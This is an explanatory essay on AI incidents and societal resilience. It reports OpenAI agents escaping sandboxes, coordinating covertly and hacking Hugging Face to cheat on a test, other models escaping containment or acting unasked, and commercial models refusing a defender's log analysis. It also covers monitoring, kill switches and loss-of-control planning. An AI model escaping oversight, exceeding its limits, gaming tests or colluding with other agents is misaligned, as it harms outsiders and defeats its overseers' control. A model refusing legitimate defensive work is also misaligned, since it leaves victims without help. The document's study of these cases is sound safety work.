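The most serious challenge to these defences so far came in July 2026, when agents run by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were looking for ways to cheat on a very difficult hacking test. OpenAI had given the test to tens of thousands of agents, in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet and stop them from communicating with each other. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

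OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, along with credentials for its databases, cloud services and internal messaging. They then gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents got into four accounts on four public services in all.

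Hugging Face repaired most of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the weaknesses the agents had used, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, and its own software was clean. It also advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

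The loss of private data could not be repaired in the same way. OpenAI found that some agents had copied private test material into a public dataset. Removing the dataset would not remove any copies other people had made. It is also hard to be sure how much data got out. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs doesn't prove that no data got out.

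Safeguards that made misuse of other companies' AI models less likely also made it harder for Hugging Face to investigate the incident and limit the damage. Hugging Face wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but the commercial models it tried first refused much of the work because the log contained real attack commands. Forlini identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It advises other defenders to have a suitable model ready before an incident.

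Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said that every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud services used a setting that only simulates the action. With the access they had, the agents could probably have deleted a lot of data. Hugging Face never had to recover from such a loss, so the small amount of destruction is not good evidence of high tolerance.

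### How long the agents went unnoticed

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. By OpenAI's own timeline, an agent first got unauthorised access to the internet on 26 May. A team at the company noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who later handled the security response did not know how important it was. On 4 July, the agents used a shared internal service so heavily that it crashed. Staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board.

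On 8 July, the day OpenAI finished the rebuild, agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board. OpenAI had fixed the crash without understanding its cause, so the misbehaviour returned, as an infection may when a patient treats only the fever. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes other warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

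Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. The last action it recovered took place on 13 July, and it disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security system raised its alert on 19 July, ten days after the attack's first recorded action and 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access. By then the agents had begun misusing credentials inside OpenAI's own network. OpenAI linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July.

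OpenAI already had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not using it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about hacking an outside company. However, OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight, so the estimate may be a poor guide to how quickly the software would catch a new kind of misbehaviour.

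Long delays are common in the other incidents of 2026:

| Incident | Delay |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 10 days from the first recorded action to OpenAI's alert |
| An OpenAI agent bypasses restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics site | Happened in June; the authorities heard in September |
| A Claude model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | About two months to detect and report |
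| An OpenAI research model contacts an outside chatbot | Up to 15 minutes to an alert, then more than two and a half hours to stop |

The Australian and chatbot cases are from TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent on the Medicare site saw individual patients' records. The false tip, one of the unintended actions Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, went to a website about unsolved murders and was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. But if detectives had acted on it, they could easily have questioned an innocent person within two months, and no later correction could have fully undone that.

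Anthropic also discovered the four intrusions by its Claude models late, when it searched old transcripts. The models' instructions described the exercise as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. A limit that exists only in the instructions gives no protection when the model can act outside it. The model may even act more recklessly because it believes nothing it does is real.

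Sometimes outsiders discover the misbehaviour first. OpenAI's agents left about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not make this public until independent researchers had published their own account. The researchers could reconstruct deleted pages because the wiki kept a history of every edit. A site's owner can use such a history to reverse unwanted changes, but on a site that almost nobody visits, those changes may go unnoticed for a long time.

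### Stopping agents sooner

In all these cases, limits helped only to the extent that the model couldn't get past them, and repairs could start only after someone noticed the problem. OpenAI's later changes address both weaknesses.

As a first step, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that automated monitors would cover all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to more thorough AI investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, it then expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, even when nothing goes wrong.

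The chatbot incident on 20 September tested the new arrangements. TechSpot reports that a research model got out of its restricted environment and contacted the chatbot for help with a question. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models and abandoned the escaped model's training run.

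A person who sees an alert may be unable to act on it. Jenkins and colleagues argue that real oversight requires enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, a procedure to follow and the practical power to intervene. On 20 September, OpenAI's staff had the information within minutes, but the mechanism for intervening did not work.

OpenAI has since built a way to halt its research models' output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A job also stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

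The Hugging Face attack gives a rough idea of how much difference this makes. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, in figures quoted by skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. That is an average of about 163 an hour. At the same rate, agents could take the following number of actions before they stopped:

| Time until the agents stop | Actions they could take |
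|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 2 |
| 15 minutes | 41 |
| 1 hour | 163 |
| 2 hours 48 minutes (the September case) | 456 |
| 10 days | 39,000 |

The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. If the new system had worked in September, the model would have stopped after about 19 minutes instead of 168. In July, it would have made almost no difference, because OpenAI did not know for ten days that there was anything to stop. Faster halts therefore help most when a company already detects misbehaviour quickly. Even then, an agent can publish a password in a single action, and the next swarm of agents may work faster than this one.

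The other main change is a barrier that, if it holds, makes some misbehaviour impossible. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that in October OpenAI stopped giving its most advanced models access to the live internet during training. A model that misbehaves in this "offline world", as the company calls it, can still damage OpenAI's own systems but has no ordinary route to anyone else's. This protects outsiders even when monitoring fails. It does not help once a company releases a model to customers, because many of them want it to use the internet.

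An offline environment can still have gaps. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated. A barrier that holds against today's models may not hold against a more capable one, so OpenAI will need to repeat the test with each new model, ideally before that model trains behind the barrier.

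## Can society absorb AI harms that developers fail to prevent?

If a developer's barriers fail, or the developer releases the model, the harm depends largely on how well everyone else has prepared. Resilience is a society's or organisation's ability to absorb a harm, keep working and recover. It matters both when people use AI in attacks and when AI agents cause harm on their own.

### The case for preparing everyone else

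Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe the path to harm in five steps. Someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI mostly act on the first two steps. Bernardi and colleagues call work on the last three "adaptation" and divide it into avoidance, defence and remedy. One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to steal secrets and sell them to a foreign state.

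| Type of adaptation | Purpose | Against the email attack | Against an attack on power or hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make the harmful use harder or riskier | Keep staff contact details private | Agree internationally to prosecute attackers |
| Defence | Keep the use from causing the initial harm | Train staff to spot fake emails | Find and patch security flaws |
| Remedy | Reduce what follows from the initial harm | Mix false documents in with the real ones | Give hospitals backup power and compensate victims |

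Their "avoidance" is closer to what biologists call resistance, because it makes attacks rarer. Remedy is tolerance, and defence includes some of each.

Bernardi and colleagues argue that controlling AI models will become harder as the models become cheaper to build. Training GPT-3 took an estimated $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later one company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. Users can also cheaply remove safeguards from models they can download, and thieves can steal models that aren't available to download. Restrictions block good uses too, since a model that refuses questions about viruses hinders medical students as well as terrorists. Bernardi and colleagues compare adaptation to flood defences and similar preparations for climate change, which receive about 27% of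 climate finance. They want adaptation to complement safeguards on models, not replace them.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they prefer resilience to "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences or bans on downloadable models. Nonproliferation relies on a single barrier, so if a model leaks or somebody finds a cheaper way to train one, a society that relied on it has little other protection. Most of the measures they propose, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, should help however AI develops. They admit that a few, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

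In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, but they expect restrictions to gain a few months at most. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Washington policy institute IAPS, cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) reads a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries, including the United States and Britain, as a sign that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep AI's hacking abilities away from criminals.

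The two approaches conflict less than this debate suggests. A few months' notice makes preparation easier, and a delay helps little unless people use it to prepare. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages for this reason.

A bigger difficulty for resilience is the number of people who have to act. A president can restrict a company by order, but protecting hospitals, schools and power grids takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US federal government is not good at this, and think this helps explain why restrictions are tempting.

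### Little money and less evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts resilience measures by whether they help a society resist, absorb, recover from or adapt to a harm. For example, a company can resist a cyberattack by requiring a second proof of identity at login, absorb it by dividing its network so that an intruder can't reach all of it, recover by restoring its systems from offline backups, and help others adapt by reporting the incident. The report found little evidence of how well these familiar precautions work against harms from AI.

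One weak point can also undo good preparation elsewhere. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work.

The same experts listed the main funding commitments as of February 2026:

| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Several causes, including technical work on AI resilience |
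| OpenAI | $50 million | AI literacy, community projects and economic opportunity |
| Anthropic | $10 million | Research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects |
| UK AI Security Institute | Up to £4 million | Projects to protect the systems society relies on |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $2 million | Research on marking AI-made media, and public education |

The first figure is a pledge, and it isn't clear how much will go to resilience. The others add up to roughly $67 million, or about 0.2% of the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024.

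### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Software security is a better test of resilience because people count both flaws and repairs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also treats the current response to AI-enabled hacking as preparation for more capable models.

A public catalogue assigns a CVE number to each known flaw in released software. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted 93,450 new entries by 9 November 2026. The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the total passed 100,000 about a week later. It also reported that VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and that attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws. Even if that share stays the same, attackers exploit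 twice as many flaws when the number recorded doubles.

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to help defenders find flaws first. It gave selected companies and open-source developers access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model it had withheld from general release. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software, and reports flaws to the maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after each program. Its figures for 2 November show how few of the suspected flaws had led to a repair:

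| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models identified | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to Anthropic's dashboard | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger | 217 |

The last two numbers differ because the dashboard counts every flaw that maintainers have fixed in a release, even if they never answered Anthropic's report. Cornelißen (2026) worked this out in *Glasswing* and criticises VulnCheck for using only the lower number. VulnCheck's comparison of 217 fixes with 37,966 findings is also too harsh, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the larger figure as every possible flaw the models flagged, before anyone checked them.

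It is fairer to compare the 629 patches with the 5,087 reports, which gives a repair rate of 12% and leaves 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, gives Anthropic's figures for May, when it had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97. The backlog tripled in less than six months. Some of it is recent reports that maintainers may soon deal with, and some will turn out not to be flaws. The figures also leave out repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products.

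Checking takes much of the time. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step, and has not yet had the capacity to report some flaws it has confirmed. In October it opened an opt-in scanning service for projects. Cornelißen writes that Anthropic sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unchecked reports at the projects' request. Sending unchecked reports speeds up reporting but leaves the checking to maintainers.

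Checking reported flaws can take a lot of work, as the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have found. In May, lead developer Daniel Stenberg described spending hours on five flaws that Mythos had "confirmed". Only one was real, and it was minor. According to VulnCheck, curl's developers later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, judged six to be minor, and had nine still to assess.

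By Anthropic's count, 94.2% of the findings that outside firms checked were genuine. But the firms had checked only about a sixth of the findings, and Anthropic counted duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as genuine. In an analysis VulnCheck cites, Claude also rated flaws as more severe than maintainers did. It rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

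Projects with more staff or fewer reports have done better. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos in a single version of its Firefox browser. *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) describes a repair effort by the software company Red Hat. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search that has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, with evidence for each, and says maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He has an interest in making this comparison, as does VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. Checking 120 reports is also much easier than checking 5,000. But these cases suggest that repairs are slow because too few people are available to check and fix the flaws, rather than because of anything particular to flaws that AI finds.

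### What a head start is worth

Early access helps defenders only if they fix flaws before attackers get similar tools. If there are more flaws than they can fix in that time,

flaws fixed in time = repair rate × length of the head start

Anthropic had counted 421 patched flaws by early September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). The count rose by 208 over the next eight weeks, or about 26 a week. At that rate, defenders with a head start of seven months, or 30 weeks, would fix about 780 flaws, less than a fifth of the November backlog. To clear the backlog in that time, they would have to fix flaws nearly six times as fast. Finding another 10,000 flaws would not increase the number fixed, although it might help defenders choose more important ones to fix first.

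Fixing the right flaws first could make a large difference. If attackers exploited 1.4% of the backlog, they would use only about 60 flaws, which maintainers could fix in less than three weeks. But nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will use, and severity ratings do not help much when almost every flaw is rated high or critical.

Attackers may find the flaws before the head start ends. By November, Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, up from two in September. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while the reports wait. If other defenders can find them, some attackers probably can too. Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck sees this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated, but it could also mean that early reporting worked. At the usual rate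 of 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about six, and a difference of four could easily be chance.

An overloaded maintainer may also have to give up part of its head start over attackers. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it was receiving so many reports. This saves its developers work, but attackers can now read about those flaws before anyone fixes them.

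Rushed repairs can cause damage themselves, as an overactive immune response can. In November 2026, the US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to hurried patching of flaws that AI had found, according to the Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme and gave more defenders access to its models. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* quotes experts who still consider repairing flaws the bottleneck. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* likewise concludes that faster discovery has not led to faster repair. More paid maintainers would help, and so would methods that remove many flaws at once. For example, DARPA, the US military's research agency, is funding a project to translate old programs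 from the language C into Rust, which prevents a common class of memory errors.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that automated searches for flaws tend to favour defenders, who can use the same tools and know their own systems better. That was broadly true of earlier tools. But an attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to check each report, write a patch and get users to install it. In a later essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may temporarily upset the balance, and call Glasswing important but insufficient.

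Patching is a form of resistance because it closes flaws attackers could use to break in. While thousands of flaws remain open, organisations also need tolerance measures, such as divided networks and offline backups, which limit the damage from a break-in whether or not anyone knew about the flaw.

### Setting a limit on wrong answers

Financial regulators already require firms to plan for failures they can't prevent. In Britain, a bank must identify its important services and set an "impact tolerance" for each one, which is the maximum disruption it will allow. It must show that it can stay within that limit in severe but plausible conditions. A bank might decide that customers can go without card payments for at most four hours, and test whether it could restore them in time after a cyberattack.

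An impact tolerance is more like an organ's tolerance capacity than a tolerance slope. Tolerance capacity is the damage an organ can take before it stops working, but a bank chooses its impact tolerance and should set it well before the point of failure.

Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that a time limit on outages misses the way AI systems often fail. If a bank that uses a model to decide on loans starts lending to a new kind of customer, the model may judge these customers badly while still answering every application on time, so the bank never exceeds its limit. Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, therefore proposes that impact tolerances should also cover wrong outputs. Regulators have not adopted this proposal as a rule.

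A bank could limit the damage from a faulty loan model by mixing test applications with known answers into the model's work and switching to human staff if it gets too many wrong. Suppose the model is normally wrong 2% of the time and the bank adds 200 test applications a week. The bank expects about four mistakes and switches if there are more than eight. If the model's error rate rises to 6%, this rule has an 85% chance of catching the change in the first week. It would also cause a false alarm about one week in fifty. The method works only if the test applications resemble the real ones, so a bank that kept using its old tests would miss a problem that affected only new kinds of customers.

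The bank also needs something to switch to. Shelby argues that a fallback that exists only on paper is not a safeguard. If a bank replaces most of its call-centre staff with an AI assistant, the few who remain can't suddenly handle every call. People's skills may also fade without practice. He recommends that firms regularly test their fallbacks and give special attention to important services that have none.

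A single bank can't solve the whole problem. If many banks rely on the same outside model, one bad update could affect all of them at once, including those that had planned to send customers elsewhere. The supplier may also change the model without telling them. British law lets the Treasury place suppliers under direct supervision if their failure would threaten the financial system, and Shelby expects large AI companies to be among them.

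### Who pays for resilience?

Resilience does not impose costs on AI companies, which Kapoor and Narayanan consider an advantage but which is also the main moral objection to it. Curl's maintainers did not decide to build Mythos, and neither did the hospitals and schools that now have to defend themselves against models like it. Small organisations may be the least able to do so. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) cites Verizon's finding that at least one in five cyber incidents the year before targeted a company with fewer than 1,000 employees. In about a quarter of those attacks, the hacker exploited a software flaw, which AI makes easier.

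The arrangement is inefficient as well as unfair. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers bear only some of the potential losses from the risks they create, so they have limited reason to reduce those risks. Other organisations also invest too little in preparation, because much of the benefit goes to others.

Legal liability can make a developer pay for part of the harm its model causes. Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer £10 million but cause other people £30 million of harm. If victims recover a fifth of their losses, the developer pays £6 million and still profits. Release becomes unprofitable only if the developer has to pay for more than a third of the harm. Victims may struggle to recover even a fifth, because a hospital, for example, often can't prove which model a hacker used or that the attack would have failed without it. Narayanan and Kapoor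 also worry that the threat of lawsuits could discourage useful technology.

The effect of insurance depends on who buys it. Hospitals that insure themselves against cyberattacks share the cost through their premiums, and the AI developer pays nothing. If the law required developers to insure against harm to others, their premiums would reflect some of the risk, and insurers could charge less for safer models. Insurers can estimate the cost of common attacks from past claims, but they have no such record for a rare disaster.

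Governments can also share the cost without proving who caused each loss. Bernardi and colleagues suggest compensation schemes for victims of cyberattacks, and Narayanan and Kapoor propose taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts, which AI has harmed. A similar tax could pay maintainers to fix software and help hospitals keep backups that work. The tax would charge careful and careless developers alike unless the rate depended on risk, but the money would be available before an attack, when it could prevent some of the damage.

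## Which harms from AI cannot be tolerated?

If a patient dies while a hospital's computers are down, tax money can pay to rebuild the computers but can't bring the patient back. The death is an irreversible harm, meaning that no practicable effort can later undo it or make up for it. Society can survive many irreversible harms and learn from them, but a few would destroy its ability to recover, and backups and compensation are no use against those.

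### What can be restored

An organ's capacity to tolerate damage depends on how fragile it is, how well it repairs itself, whether it has spare parts, and how much the rest of the body suffers when it is damaged. The same four factors apply to the things an AI system might damage, although the assessments here are rough judgements rather than measurements.

| Asset | What people can restore | How fast | What makes up for the rest |
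|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Nearly everything, from copies | Minutes to hours | Programmers redo the missing work |
| Bank ledger | Balances, from backups and other banks' records | Hours to weeks | The bank repays customers |
| Power grid | The supply | Hours to days, or over a year if large equipment is destroyed | Generators, for a while |
| Private data | Passwords, but not secrecy | Minutes for a password, never for a secret | Money for the victims |
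| Human lives | Nothing | Never | Money for the family, which replaces only lost income |
| Published model weights | Nothing, once others have copies | Never | Defences against what the model can do |
| Released pathogen | Control of the outbreak, though not the lives lost | Weeks to decades | Vaccines and treatment |
| Political control | Everything, if courts and elections still work | Years, or never | Nothing |

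A code repository, like the liver, can usually recover from severe damage. An agent can wreck it with one command, but the programmers who work on it usually have full copies on their own computers, and any of those copies can replace it. The damage stays small unless the faulty code has already gone out to customers.

The entries in a bank's ledger depend on each other, as nerve cells do. Suppose an agent records a false deposit on Monday and the customer spends it on Tuesday. Restoring Sunday's backup would also erase two days of genuine payments, which the bank would then have to re-enter and check against other banks' records. But money is unusually easy to replace, since a customer who loses £500 is just as well off with a different £500. A bank that can afford the repayments can therefore tolerate a lot of damage to its ledger.

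A power grid is more like the lungs, because everything else soon fails without it. Supply has to match demand from second to second, so the loss of one line can overload its neighbours. If the equipment switches itself off before it is damaged, engineers can usually restart the grid within days. But manufacturers build the largest transformers to order, and replacing one can take more than a year. A hospital's diesel generator won't last that long without fuel deliveries, which also depend on electricity.

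Copies protect a repository against loss, but they also make a leak permanent. A patient can change a stolen password but not a stolen medical history. Similarly, a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, can take them off its website but can't recall the copies other people have downloaded. How much this matters depends on what the model can do. A pathogen makes its own copies, so a single release can grow into a pandemic. Health officials may stop it if they find the first few cases. After that, eradication can take decades, and smallpox is the only human disease people have eradicated so far.

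Loss of political control is the hardest harm to classify, because repairing the others depends on political control. If a government uses a faulty AI system to decide who gets benefits, courts can order it to repay people and voters can replace the ministers. If AI systems, or a few people who command them, also control the courts, the police and the elections, nobody is left who can order a repair. In Duneau and colleagues' model of infected flies, damage weakened the defences that would have prevented further damage. A society that loses control of its institutions could decline in the same way.

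### Is everything irreversible?

The word "irreversible" covers too much to be a useful warning by itself. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this objection in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). He points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working will never get the afternoon back. Losing a wisdom tooth is also permanent, but nobody wants special precautions against it. In many other cases, people could reverse the harm if they were willing to pay enough, so reversibility is a matter of degree.

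On this view, permanence mostly makes a serious harm more serious. Sunstein adds that some lost things have no equivalent. When people mourn an extinct species, they don't mean that it was worth a very large sum of money. Similarly, compensation may help the family of someone who dies because of an AI system's mistake, but it doesn't replace that person.

One way to decide which harms a society can't tolerate is to ask who would be left to respond. A death is irreversible, but the harm is bounded because doctors, engineers and regulators are still there to find out what went wrong and prevent the next one. The same is true of a leak of medical records, and even of an epidemic that kills a million people, though calling such an epidemic "tolerable" in the everyday sense would be grotesque. Harms that remove the people or institutions needed for recovery are different in kind. Sunstein (2006),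 in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, likewise proposed separate precautionary principles for irreversible harms and catastrophic ones.

### The arithmetic of ruin

Suppose that every year there is a 1% chance of a loss from which nobody can recover. The chance of escaping it for 50 years is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

or about 60%. The chance of escaping it for a century is 37%. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.1% raises the 50-year figure to 95%.

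Savings in good years can offset a recoverable loss. Suppose a company saves £1 million a year by leaving an AI agent unsupervised, but this creates a 1% chance each year of a £50 million accident. Accidents then cost it £500,000 a year on average, so the company gains overall, as long as it is insured or rich enough to survive an accident.

Savings can't make up for a loss that is final. A society could grow 5% richer each year by accepting a 1% yearly risk of destroying itself. After 50 years, it would be either about 11 times as rich or gone. Its average wealth across the two outcomes, weighted by probability, would be almost seven times what it started with. But wealth in one outcome can't compensate for ruin in the other, and counting ruin as zero wealth leaves out everything the society would have had afterwards.

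The calculation uses a constant yearly risk. If people learned from experience and halved the risk every decade, the chance of getting through 50 years would be 82%, and it would hardly fall after that. Nobody knows whether the yearly risk from AI is near 1%, or whether it is rising or falling.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such dangers existential risks, meaning risks that threaten humanity's entire future. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he argues that on many theories of value, even a small reduction in existential risk is worth an enormous amount. As an illustration, he supposes that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, which makes about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average.

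Many people distrust this argument because it gives possible future people the same weight as living ones and lets a tiny, unverifiable probability outweigh almost anything else. But there is a case for caution even counting only people now alive, since a 1% chance of killing them all amounts to about 80 million expected deaths.

Bostrom also argued, in *Existential Risks* (2002), that trial and error can't work for a disaster that has no survivors. People's ways of coping with danger come from long experience of disasters such as car crashes, earthquakes and influenza, which happened many times and left survivors to draw lessons.

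This also restricts what damage limitation can do. Backups, spending caps and insurance reduce the harm from each instance of misbehaviour only if somebody is left to restore the backup or spend the insurance money. People can guard against a final loss by making the event less likely, or by changing conditions beforehand so that the same event would no longer be final.

### Paying to keep options open

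Economists have a separate argument for avoiding irreversible steps, which applies to bounded harms too. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher give the example of a redwood forest that its owners could preserve or cut down. If the owners don't yet know what the forest is worth, they have an extra reason to wait, because cutting it down removes the chance to decide once they know more.

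OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the argument as a choice over two periods. In a version with simpler, invented numbers, the owners of a forest must clear it before they can farm the land, which earns 60 per period. If left standing, the forest is worth 20 in the first period. In the second, there is a 50% chance that its plants turn out to contain something valuable. The forest is then worth 200 if they do and nothing if they don't.

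| Decision | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the forest now | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Preserve it for good | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Wait, find out, then decide | 20 | 130 | 150 |

Waiting is worth 30 more than either commitment, because the owners can learn whether the forest is valuable, then keep it if it is and farm the land if it isn't. If they learned nothing new before the second period, waiting would be worth 120, the same as the other choices.

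The same logic applies to publishing a model's weights. A developer that holds them back can still publish next year, but it can't recall them once it has published them. The delay is most useful if the developer spends it testing what the model can do, and of little use if it just waits. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply similar reasoning to a whole country. They want the United States to focus on avoiding strategic disaster and keeping its long-term options open, whatever course AI takes.

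Sunstein's second objection, which is harder to answer than the one about tennis, is that caution can also cause irreversible losses. Replacing coal with nuclear power slows climate change but creates dangers of its own, and money spent on the wrong equipment can't be recovered. If a developer holds back an AI model that might have helped to find a drug, patients may die during the delay. Irreversibility therefore can't settle a decision until somebody has compared the irreversible losses on both sides.

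The distinction between bounded and final harm helps with that comparison. The harm from delaying a release is usually bounded, even when it includes deaths, and the developer can still release the model later. A real risk of final harm is a strong reason to wait, but there is no reason to wait if the worst the model could do is write spam. The comparison becomes much harder if the delay could itself be disastrous, for example because a more reckless developer releases a similar model first.

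### When control is costly or impossible to regain

The standard definition of AI loss of control describes AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its emergency plan on the distinction between these two cases. If control cannot be regained, no response will help, so all the useful work has to happen beforehand. If it can, the right response depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial.

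In an accidental case, no AI system is trying to escape control. For instance, many automated systems might react to one another so fast that they use up a country's electricity before anyone can step in. Disconnecting them from one another ends the problem. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends circuit-breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices plunge, and nuclear reactors shut down when their readings exceed safe limits. If a circuit-breaker itself fails, it should leave the systems disconnected.

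An adversarial AI is trying to undermine human control and will adapt to whatever people do. Here Gruetzemacher recommends escalation, in which officials authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they have checked that the threat is gone. He sorts the measures into three classes:

| Class | Adversarial AI | Accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints |
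| 1 | Shutting down networks and denying computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down electricity and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

His example of a Class 0 incident is an agent in a data centre that gains access to outside networks and spreads malicious software by exploiting unknown flaws. The developer detects this, shuts the agent down, and either stops testing the model or tests it somewhere more secure. He published this in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in much the same way. Responding to that attack did not require shutting down national infrastructure. The attack also shows how hard classification can be, because the agents deliberately attacked a company, but apparently only to do well on a test.

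Gruetzemacher does not cover how to detect an incident or verify what it is. This is a serious gap, because officials must know what kind of incident they face before they can choose a response. RAND, an American research institute, ran an exercise four times in which participants played senior US officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that identifying who or what was responsible was a key need.

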